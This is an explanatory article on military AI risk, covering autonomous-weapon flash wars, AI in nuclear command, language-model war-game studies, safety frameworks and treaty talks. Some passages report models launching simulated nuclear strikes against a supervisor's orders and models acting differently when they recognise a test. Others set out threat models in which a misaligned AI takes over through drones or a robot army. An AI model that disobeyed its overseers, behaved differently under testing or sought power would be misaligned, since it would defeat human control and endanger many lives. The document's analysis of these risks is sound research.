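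A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* thinks that using AI to seize a country would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself. The plotters would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup, and they could not easily use other people to control it. A ruler who had replaced his soldiers with robots so that nobody could refuse his orders would have no army to send against the robots if they stopped obeying him. The commenter concedes that if the AI handed over power as instructed, this would be a sign that it was aligned with the person who used it.

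## How autonomous weapons could start or widen a war

People could lose control of a war even if every AI system in it did what its owner wanted. Suppose two hostile countries guard a border with autonomous weapons, and both have programmed their weapons to fire back when attacked. One weapon mistakes a flock of birds for incoming drones and fires. The other side's weapons shoot back. A battle has begun, although neither government chose to fight and no AI had goals of its own.

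### Escalation faster than people can react

Paul Scharre calls this a "flash war". In an interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, he says that machines control only a narrow part of warfare today, chiefly missile defence. He expects this part to grow over several decades, until thousands of drones on each side are reacting to each other along a whole front. Commanders, like coaches on the sidelines, could then change the general instructions but not control each move.

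Armies may let machines make decisions even if they dislike doing so. Scharre recalls Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asking how to respond to an enemy whose machines make bad decisions, but faster.

A mistake could grow very quickly. Suppose that each side answers an attack within ten seconds and fires 20 per cent more shots than it received. After *n* replies, one mistaken shot has become

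1.2ⁿ

shots. That is about 240 after five minutes and about 56,000 after ten. Real weapons would run out of ammunition first, but an officer who needed ten minutes to notice the shooting, find the cause and get permission to stop it would be too late to prevent a battle.

If each side fired 10 per cent fewer shots than it received, the exchange would die out after about ten shots. One cautious side may not be enough to end it, though. If that side fires 0.9 shots for each one it receives and its enemy fires 1.3, the shooting still grows by 17 per cent with every pair of replies.

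Two booksellers' pricing programs drove each other's prices up in a similar way on Amazon in 2011. One kept its price just below the other's, while the other kept its price about 27 per cent above the first's. The price of a book about the genetics of flies passed $23 million before anyone stepped in.

Scharre himself compares this risk to stock-market "flash crashes", in which trading programs react to each other within milliseconds. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, most of it within minutes, and then recovered much of the loss the same afternoon. The recovery began after an automatic safeguard paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. Scharre points out that war has no such safeguard, because nobody can pause the fighting on both sides. Exchanges also cancelled the most extreme trades later, but deaths in a war cannot be reversed.

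Drones are slower than trading programs because they have to fly to their targets and people have to replace the ones that are lost. A flash war on a border might therefore end within hours, though with a lot of damage. Whether it became a larger war would depend on how the two governments responded. They would find it harder to wait if the weapons had hit crewed ships, command centres or nuclear forces.

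### The predictability dilemma

An army could program its weapons to pause after a certain number of shots. But an enemy who knew the number could draw that many shots and then attack during the pause.

Commanders want to know what their weapons will do, which is already difficult because a battle may look nothing like the training data. But when autonomous weapons fight each other, Aguirre argues, predictability is also a weakness. If a drone always chases the strongest radar signal, the enemy can use a cheap transmitter to lead it away, or towards a hospital. Its designers therefore have a reason to let it improvise, but the more it improvises, the less its owner knows about what it will do. Aguirre expects both sides to let their weapons improvise while also competing on speed, until the weapons react to each other in ways that nobody can foresee or interrupt.

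Designers can avoid part of the dilemma by making a weapon's tactics unpredictable but its limits fixed. For example, a drone could choose its route at random but never cross a particular border. An enemy who discovered this limit could shelter behind the border, but armies have accepted limits before despite this kind of disadvantage. During the Korean War, the United States largely kept its pilots from attacking airfields in China, although enemy fighters were flying from them. It is less clear that a country would keep to its limits in a war it was losing.

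### Control failures that have already happened

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply a method that safety engineers use in industries where accidents can kill. The method treats safety as a problem of control. A controller sends commands to some process and gets information back about the results. Control can fail in four ways:

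- The controller does not give a necessary command.
- It gives a command that causes harm.
- It gives the right command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It continues a command for too long or stops it too soon.

Barrett and colleagues describe several ways AI could cause such failures. If the AI is much faster than its human controllers, they have to predict what it will do instead of reacting, and their predictions may be poor. The controllers may also depend on the AI so heavily that they are unwilling to switch it off. Precautions can decay too, because people who have gone years without an accident may mistake luck for safety.

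The study illustrates its method with an invented intelligence agency that uses AI to look for bomb threats in private messages, but the method also fits real military cases well. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries mistook a British aircraft and a US Navy aircraft for missiles and shot them down, killing three people. Nobody stopped the harmful commands in time. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the system was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

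In September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted the warning because the system was new and he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Radar operators also told him they could see nothing. He correctly reported a malfunction, though he later said he had put the chance of a real attack at 50 per cent.

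Scharre doubts that an automated system would have stepped back as Petrov did. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, replied that this was a better argument against rigid programs than against language models, which can discuss what is at stake and why an attack with five missiles would be odd. Petrov also had several minutes to telephone the radar operators. An officer with equally good judgement might not have time to use it in a flash war.

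Barrett and colleagues leave out harm that arises when separate AI systems interact. Their method can explain how one army might lose control of its own weapons, but not how a flash war could start even if each army's system had passed its own safety checks.

### The expected cost of a small increase in risk

Aguirre argues that autonomous weapons would be a bad bargain even if they saved many soldiers, because they could make nuclear war slightly more likely. He cites estimates that the chance of nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades is between 0.5 and 20 per cent, and assumes that such a war would kill 1 to 7 billion people in its first year. He then supposes that autonomous weapons raise the chance by a tenth, for example from 10 to 11 per cent. The expected number of extra deaths is

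chance of nuclear war × 0.1 × deaths in a nuclear war

With his lowest figures, this gives

0.005 × 0.1 × 1 billion = 500,000

and with his highest,

0.2 × 0.1 × 7 billion = 140 million

Aguirre gives 150 million as the upper figure. These figures are averages over possible futures, most with no nuclear war and a few with billions of deaths.

| Input | Aguirre's range | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
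| Chance of nuclear war | 0.5% to 20% | Changes it by a factor of 40 |
| Deaths in a nuclear war | 1 to 7 billion | Changes it by a factor of 7 |
| Increase due to autonomous weapons | 10% only | Decides whether there are any extra deaths at all |

The argument depends on the table's last row, but Aguirre offers no evidence for the size of the increase. If the increase were 1 per cent, the range would be 50,000 to 14 million. If autonomous weapons made nuclear war less likely, perhaps by helping small countries deter invasions, by the same calculation they would save lives.

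Aguirre's reply is that the increase need not be large. He thinks that replacing soldiers with machines would save tens of thousands of lives at most. Let *S* be the number of soldiers saved, *N* the deaths in a nuclear war, and *p* and *p*′ the chances of nuclear war without and with autonomous weapons. The weapons cost more lives than they save if

(*p*′ − *p*) × *N* > *S*

Using his lowest estimates, if autonomous weapons saved 50,000 soldiers, an increase of more than 1 per cent in the chance of nuclear war would outweigh that benefit. But the war in Ukraine has shown that his figure for soldiers may be too low. If the weapons could save 500,000 soldiers, the increase would have to exceed 10 per cent to outweigh the benefit using his lowest estimates, but only about 0.04 per cent using his highest.

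### AI and nuclear command

In a book chapter on global catastrophic risk, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke compare swarms of autonomous weapons with military AI that affects nuclear weapons. They count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least a million people across several regions within a few years. They doubt that swarms will cause such a catastrophe soon, but think that AI could contribute to a nuclear war that would cause one.

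Their case against swarms relies partly on an outdated 2019 forecast that the whole world would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Russia alone now makes drones by the million. Their comparison with nuclear weapons still holds, because those weapons already exist, while a swarm that could kill millions of people would first have to be built and delivered. An American nuclear war plan from 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the countries it targeted. AI could cause a catastrophe of that size without adding any destructive power, by making someone more likely to use the nuclear weapons that already exist.

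Maas and colleagues describe six ways this could happen:

- Governments could let AI authorise a launch or choose nuclear targets.
- AI could speed up a conflict and leave leaders less time to decide. Even a false belief about an enemy's AI could put pressure on them.
- AI could fail in a system that nuclear forces depend on, such as the electricity grid.
- AI-generated falsehoods could confuse leaders, and a third party could use them to set two nuclear states against each other.
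- Hackers could use AI to attack nuclear command systems.
- AI could make nuclear forces easier to find, for example through cheap naval drones that track submarines.

Drones could raise the risk of nuclear war even if they never fire. Countries hide some nuclear weapons on submarines so that they can retaliate after an attack. A government that saw an enemy's drones waiting near its submarines could not be sure they were only watching. It might fear that it was about to lose its ability to retaliate and use its nuclear weapons first.

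Few governments seem to want a machine to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. By December 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had stated in some form that humans would keep control of that decision, according to Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026). Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed this for the United States and China in November 2024. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system could launch a retaliatory strike almost automatically if it detected a nuclear attack and lost contact with the Kremlin, but even that system kept a few people in the process.

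These promises are worth having, but other countries cannot easily check them, and they fully cover only the first of the six dangers. A president could personally make the final decision after AI had detected the supposed attack, summarised the intelligence and listed the options. Scharre thinks AI could help by giving leaders more reliable warnings and more time. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) fear that current AI will instead overwhelm leaders with information, speed up escalation and amplify leaders' blind spots.

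An incident in spring 2026 supports the concern about bad information. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report indicating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force (Biddle, 2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, citing a CNN report). Shortly before the planned operation, officials discovered that the claim was false (Mehta, 2026, *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*). The account comes from CNN's sources (Campbell, 2026, *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*).

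It would have taken many more bad decisions for the incident to lead to human extinction, which Biddle thinks was possible. In 1993, the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stuck at sea for weeks until inspectors searched it and found none. China was furious, but there was no war. The 2026 error was still dangerous, since an armed boarding could have gone wrong and human checking caught the error only just in time. It involved neither an autonomous weapon nor a misaligned AI.

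### Language models in simulated crises

Officers already use language models for intelligence and planning, so researchers have tested what the models do when they make the decisions. In an early experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of invented countries. Each simulation had eight countries, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. Some began with an invasion or a cyberattack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five models escalated at first, that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and that most of the models occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. It adds that Xu and colleagues (2025) got similar results from 12 newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

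Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran longer games in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash playing the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to full nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a leader's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that leader knew the change was unintended.

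In 95 per cent of the games, both sides made nuclear threats or other nuclear signals. That figure does not refer to the use of nuclear weapons, which was less common:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for use on a battlefield. In simulation, Gemini chose full nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident made an already extreme choice more severe.

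Payne offered the models eight ways to give ground, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and they never used any of them. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks.

Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. In games without one, it used nuclear weapons in one game out of six (counting both sides when it played itself) and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in all eight and won six. A tester who saw only the games without a deadline might have concluded that GPT-5.2 was too passive to be dangerous.

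### Whether simulated choices predict real ones

Payne's games differ from real crises in ways that encourage escalation. They have winners and losers, so a model facing defeat on the last turn has little reason to hold back, and no real people die if it attacks. Accidents in the games can only worsen the crisis. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios.

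Human players start simulated nuclear wars too. Proud Prophet, a 1983 Pentagon war game, ended in nuclear war, but no leader has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Comparing models with people in the same game is therefore more informative than counting simulated strikes. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that changes to the scenario affected the models significantly.

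*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a test developed by Scale AI and CSIS, also cites evidence that rewording a crisis prompt, or simply running it again, changes what models decide. The benchmark therefore repeats each question, shuffles the answers and adds different framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran all his simulations in English and investigates whether models might show more restraint in other languages. Models may also answer differently when it is obvious that they are being tested, a problem that *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) examines.

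League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had AI players act out a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries. They argue that nobody yet knows what causes escalation in such games. It might come from the models' training, the instructions or the rules of the game. The remedy depends on the cause, because better instructions would do little about a tendency that came from training.

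The simulations don't reliably show how often a real crisis would end in nuclear war, especially since governments use models to advise leaders, not replace them. They are more useful as evidence that a model that shows restraint in one situation may not do so in another. That inconsistency would be a problem for an officer relying on the model's advice, even if the model were usually more cautious than a person.

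### Why AI may not cause the next big war

Burdette, Mueller and colleagues at RAND take a more reassuring view in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (2025). One of the six ways is through accidents, including loss of control, and another is through bad advice from AI. The other four are political. AI could tempt a country that has gained a military advantage to start a war, frighten its rival into attacking first, make war seem cheaper, or cause unrest that leaders try to distract from by fighting abroad.

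They think none of these is likely to start a major war directly, because the things that have restrained leaders in the past still apply. They usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons make aggression very risky, and human oversight and diplomatic institutions give leaders ways to stop. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* similarly argues that AI will not start a nuclear war anytime soon.

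This restraint can work, and using uncrewed machines can even make it easier. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump approved strikes in response. He called them off after hearing that they might kill 150 people, which he considered out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. If the aircraft had carried a crew, he would have been under more pressure to retaliate.

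But less serious losses could also make governments more willing to take risks, as Aguirre fears. Trump also had hours to change his mind. The RAND team's argument is weakest when leaders don't have that time, because autonomous weapons can sink a crewed ship or hit a missile base before either government knows that fighting has begun.

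## Whether AI safety work has given weapons too little weight

AI safety researchers have an obvious reason to study autonomous weapons if these could start a war that neither side chose. Several critics say the field has neglected weapons in favour of superintelligence and other dangers that begin inside computers. They are claiming that weapons get little attention in AI safety work, that weapons carry a risk comparable to the dangers that get more, and that more attention would help. One claim can be true without the others, because a danger that few people study may be small, and more study may do little to reduce a large one.

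### What current documents cover

The first claim is the easiest to check, because governments and companies publish lists of the AI risks they take most seriously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes which model abilities would call for stronger precautions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks, and California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish such frameworks since January 2026. The European Union's AI Act covers AI products much more broadly.

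| Document | Weapons and attacks | Robots and physical action | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | Robotics is one of the types of AI described | No section of its own |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, AI that speeds up weapons research | AI that speeds up robotics research | Government use, as a possible later setting for sabotage by misaligned AI |
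| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks; nuclear and radiological weapons under study | No category | No category |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks | No category | No category |
| California's SB 53 | The same as Google DeepMind | Violence by a model acting without meaningful human oversight | Leaves out lawful activity of the federal government |
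| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The same as Google DeepMind | Most advanced robots count as high-risk | Leaves out systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |

Most of these documents deal with weapons that AI could help a person make, and contain much less about weapons it could aim or fire. According to its contents list, the International AI Safety Report has about seven pages on cyberattacks, seven on biological and chemical risks and eight on loss of control, but no section on autonomous weapons.

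Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition to risks from the most capable general-purpose systems. They say it complements broader efforts such as the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, but that panel's mandate covers only non-military uses. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) calls military applications an important part of AI safety governance but leaves them out because its research is about civilian settings. EU lawmakers also excluded military AI, reasoning that national security is a matter for member states and that international law is a better place to regulate military uses. Each exclusion is reasonable by itself, but together they leave military AI mostly to defence ministries and to diplomats who have not agreed on a treaty.

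Companies also have a good reason to concentrate on biological weapons. Their frameworks address the risk their own models add, and a frontier model might help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a pathogen. The Zaporizhzhia drone did not use a frontier model, so OpenAI and Google could not have prevented that attack by testing their models more carefully.

This defence is less convincing for command-centre software, where armed forces use frontier models. One threshold in Anthropic's policy covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets, if they could carry out sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply mainly inside AI companies in the near term and to government systems only "down the line". Yet US forces had already used Claude to help plan strikes on Iran. That use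 did not necessarily cross the threshold, because the model would also have to be capable of serious sabotage, but it suggests that government systems deserve attention now.

Another Anthropic threshold covers AI that could automate research in fields where fast progress might upset the balance of power, including, by Anthropic's account, weapons development and robotics. For now, Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research, which suits current models better and could speed up everything else. The threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. The ability to design a much better attack drone would not be enough to meet it.

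SB 53 comes closest to covering an AI that kills people directly. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident can involve a model that evades its developer's control, or one that acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder or assault if a person did it. The law might therefore cover a private company's armed robot if a frontier model controlled it, but it would not cover the same robot in a lawful US Army operation.

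Even people who check these frameworks for gaps may not look for autonomous weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) says that the South Korean internet company NAVER covers loss of control and biological and chemical weapons. It faults NAVER for leaving out nuclear and radiological risks, automated AI research and manipulation, but does not list autonomous weapons among the omissions.

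### The critics and a counterexample

The charge that AI safety work gives weapons too little weight was originally based on an impression. In 2020, Aguirre wrote in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* that parts of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good, seemed sceptical that autonomous weapons mattered much. He added that he had never seen anyone argue for that scepticism in detail or in writing.

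Simmons-Edler and colleagues made a more specific case in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024). They wrote that autonomous weapons had recently received little attention compared with superintelligent AI, although their danger required fewer assumptions about future technology. If machines replace soldiers, governments lose fewer of their own people and face less political backlash for starting wars. Small conflicts between well-armed rivals could then become more common, and some might escalate. None of this requires AI that is smarter than people. Other things being equal, a danger that requires fewer assumptions is more likely, but it is not necessarily as severe as one that requires more.

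In 2026 critics often objected that people were already dying. Nick French, introducing an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), wrote that warnings of a future apocalypse should not make readers forget that AI was killing people in wars. Sparrow has called for a ban on autonomous weapons, but he thought little was left to the drone in the Zaporizhzhia attack, because someone had already chosen the petrol station and the kind of object to hit. He pointed out that an American anti-ship missile can already target the most valuable ship in a group, and that later missiles in the same wave target the next most valuable. He is more worried that armed forces will hand over more and more of these decisions.

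Benjamin Alt, Laurie Burns-Mill and Andrew Nelson think AI safety has paid too little attention to robots in general. Dubber and Lazar say both safety researchers and military ethicists have overlooked cyber agents.

The charge has clear exceptions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), a widely read survey from the Center for AI Safety, treats a military arms race as a major source of danger. It discusses autonomous weapons, cyberwarfare and automated command, and argues that states might accept a risk of human extinction to avoid defeat by a rival. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risk of extinction from AI, also made *Slaughterbots*, a short film about lethal drones. Forethought has studied how robot armies could be used in coups, and several AI takeover scenarios include drones.

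The charge is therefore much fairer when applied to the tests companies run before releasing a model than to what AI safety researchers write. This matters because a company can delay a release if a model fails a test, but nobody has to act on an essay about an arms race.

### The case for concentrating on superintelligence

Someone who thinks weapons are a distraction could cite Bostrom and Yudkowsky's claim that a superintelligence would invent its own means of killing people. If so, existing drones would make little difference. A misaligned AI might also use disease, hacking or persuasion, so removing one of its options would leave the others. Preventing misalignment, or catching a misaligned AI early, would deal with all of them.

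A simple model shows when this argument is strong. Let *m* be the chance that a misaligned AI gets loose and tries to take over. Suppose that it has *k* independent routes to power, each with a chance *r* of working. The chance of a takeover is

*m* × (1 − (1 − *r*)ᵏ)

If *m* is 10 per cent, *r* is 50 per cent and there are three routes, the chance of a takeover is 8.75 per cent. Closing one route reduces it to 7.5 per cent, while halving *m* reduces it to about 4.4 per cent. With ten routes, closing one reduces the chance only from 9.99 to 9.98 per cent. These figures are invented, but a very capable AI would probably have many routes, in which case work on preventing misalignment would be far more valuable than work on drones.

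A weaker AI may have only two routes. Closing one would then reduce the chance of a takeover from 7.5 to 5 per cent, and perhaps further, since Carlsmith argues that an AI with poor odds might not try. The choice between working on weapons and working on misalignment therefore depends partly on which kind of AI seems likely to escape first, and partly on how soon superintelligence arrives. If it is only a few years away, a weapons treaty that takes effect in the 2030s will come too late to stop it from using drones.

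The formula also leaves out disasters that do not need a misaligned AI, such as a flash war or a coup with an obedient robot army. Solving misalignment would do little about flash wars and could make coups easier.

Whether these dangers are comparable to misaligned superintelligence depends on the outcome. Drones alone are unlikely to cause human extinction. The greater danger could be that they make nuclear war more likely, though nobody knows by how much. A robot army that nobody could defeat might also make a dictatorship permanent, which would be an existential catastrophe even if most people survived.

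These replies justify some work on weapons, but they do not show that it deserves as much effort as work on misaligned AI, especially from researchers who expect superintelligence soon and know little about armed forces.

### Whether safe chatbots would lead to safe robots

Another reason to leave weapons and robots aside is the hope that methods developed for language models will work on machines too. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson dispute this in *Building safe physical AI* (2026). By physical AI they mean any AI that acts on the world through moving parts and with some autonomy, including drones, driverless cars and factory robots. They give several reasons why existing safety methods may not be enough:

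- Robots respond to images, touch and the position of their own limbs as well as words. Researchers have misled robots by putting text on posters and bags, and the trick worked in different light and from different angles.
- A robot's output is movement, which is harder to check than a sentence. The same instruction may be safe in an empty kitchen and dangerous in one with a child in it.
- A company can withdraw a faulty chatbot by changing the model on its servers. Withdrawing a fleet of robots may mean visiting warehouses, hospitals and homes.
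- Models may recognise a simulation and behave better in it. Tests in the real world are slow and expensive, and some would be unethical.

War would make all of these problems worse. An enemy would put misleading signs where drones could see them, and jamming would cut off the connection a developer might use to switch a drone off. A permanent connection would make shutdown easier but would also give hackers a way in.

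Armies might also refuse to give up capability for safety. Alt and colleagues cite a test called IS-Bench, in which making models reason about safety before acting made them safer but considerably less capable. A factory might accept a slower robot for the sake of safety, but a commander would find that harder if the enemy had faster ones.

They also answer people who expect a superintelligent language model to "solve" robotics, and presumably its safety too. They argue that physical work takes many different abilities, which AI will acquire gradually as people put it into more machines. Meanwhile, people can still choose what kinds of machine to build. This is a good reason to expect some time to prepare, although that time could be short if AI speeds up research as much as Cotra expects.

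Alt and colleagues have a stake in the answer because they are starting a laboratory for physical AI safety and looking for collaborators. They write mostly about civilian robots, but their technical points also apply to armed ones, which need at least the same abilities to see, plan and move.

### Weapons rules as practice for governing advanced AI

The third claim, that more attention would help, does not depend entirely on how dangerous the weapons are. Aguirre argues that rules on autonomous weapons would be a "dry-run" for governing artificial general intelligence. Countries developing either technology may rush for fear of coming second. Both technologies involve secrecy, powerful states and systems that are hard to predict. He adds that the danger of both comes from incompetence in early versions and competence in later ones.

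Governing advanced AI would require rivals such as the United States and China to accept limits on something each considers vital to its security. Aguirre doubts that the institutions for this would appear quickly when needed. Civilian bodies such as the OECD usually leave out military matters to make agreement easier, so they get no practice at the hardest part. In 2020 he thought autonomous weapons offered military powers the easiest chance to cooperate, because most AI researchers opposed an arms race in them, the public disliked them, and few interest groups were pushing for them.

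Some readers of the essay were unconvinced. One thought there was a more than 30 per cent chance that a company would build the first very powerful AI for science or profit, and doubted that a treaty about warfare would be the right model for regulating it. The same reader thought requiring human approval would achieve little if an officer just pressed "confirm" all day without understanding the choices.

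Another objected that Aguirre's institute had campaigned as though some good law obviously existed, without showing that any particular rule would do more good than harm. A bad rule could hold back useful technology or be abused by autocratic governments. It could also damage the trust that AI safety researchers would need when they later asked for rules on advanced AI.

Aguirre replied that international agreements tend to make later agreements easier instead of using up goodwill. He argued that armed forces would have some policy on autonomous weapons whatever campaigners did, so the choice was between policies. He compared a possible treaty to the Biological Weapons Convention, which he thought had made the world safer without harming the biotechnology industry.

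That comparison is less encouraging than he suggests. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention has no inspectors, and inspecting the software in a drone could be harder than inspecting a laboratory, because an army could change the software the next day. The convention may still have discouraged other countries from building such weapons, but it is a poor model for an agreement on advanced AI in which each side would need to know whether the other was cheating.

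The critic's demand for proof is reasonable when someone proposes a particular rule. Aguirre's essay does not contain a rule precise enough to test. But requiring proof before anyone works on the subject would be too strict, because part of that work is finding out which rules would help.

### The Geneva conference

Diplomats had a chance to produce such a rule in Geneva in November 2026, at a conference of the 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Support for action looked strong beforehand. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that 163 countries had voted for a resolution on October 29. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty text in 2027. Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed a slower timetable of 15 days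 of negotiations in each of the next two years.

Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, prevented formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. The United States suggested five more years of talks about optional guidelines. European diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

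Delegates at the UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed to keep talking until 2028 and to "elaborate" an instrument, without saying whether it would be binding. Countries that wanted a treaty had softened their demands in the final hours because they feared getting nothing. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who complained that states had agreed to just talk "for the 14th year". The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a significant achievement, and a diplomat quoted in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) said a treaty protocol was still possible.

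This counts against the rehearsal argument. If autonomous weapons were the easiest case, thirteen years without a treaty suggest that agreement on advanced AI will be very hard. But they may no longer be the easiest case, because the interest groups that Aguirre found missing in 2020 now exist. Armies have learned from the war in Ukraine how useful such weapons are, and the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026.

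Limits on advanced AI could also be easier to check than limits on drones. Anyone can buy a computer like the one in the Zaporizhzhia drone, but training a frontier model takes a huge number of expensive chips in large data centres, which only a few companies can afford. Governments would therefore have fewer places to inspect. They might agree on limits for data centres but not for drones, or the other way round.

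The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons did give participants experience, mostly of how a consensus rule lets a few countries block what a large majority wants. Campaigners against landmines and cluster bombs faced the same obstacle in the same forum. They took their negotiations elsewhere and got treaties in 1997 and 2008, although the United States, Russia and China did not join. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could do the same. This approach would help little with advanced AI, because the United States and China build nearly all the frontier models and could stay out of that treaty too.

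Measures short of a total ban may have better prospects. According to Rodriguez's summary of her interview with him, Scharre thinks a total ban on autonomous weapons is unlikely but considers "circuit breakers" vital. These would give commanders a way to stop a flash war before it spread. He also disputes that there is an AI arms race in spending, since AI accounts for only about 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. He thinks countries are competing to adopt the technology best.

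Governments have also begun to discuss the software that would matter most to a misaligned AI. According to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies armed conflict, they have widened their talks on autonomous weapons since 2023 to include AI for targeting, planning and intelligence. In 2025 the UN General Assembly, where no single country can veto a resolution, began its own discussions in New York. Its resolutions do not bind states, but the votes can show how isolated the opponents of a rule are.

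### American and Chinese statements on human control

Presidents Trump and Xi, whose countries' agreement matters most, also discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control".

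Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement from the talks included this.

Such a promise covers more than the one Biden and Xi made in 2024, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it is also much vaguer. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon to attack any radar in an area is "involved" in the decision, so both countries could keep the promise and continue deploying weapons that choose their own targets. The promise would rule out very little unless the two governments agreed on what a person must know and be able to stop.

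The order of events does not fit the rehearsal argument well. After an earlier summit in September, the United States had already announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments began discussing advanced AI before settling anything about autonomous weapons, so agreement on weapons was not a necessary first step. Aguirre was right, though, that military questions would come up as soon as rivals talked seriously about AI.

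### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A company can also try to limit military AI through its contracts. Anthropic asked the US government for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to control autonomous weapons, though he did not oppose such weapons in principle. OpenAI, by contrast, removed a general ban on military use from its policies in 2024, and in 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

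The government rejected all restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a company's products from defence contracts. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one on September 25. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

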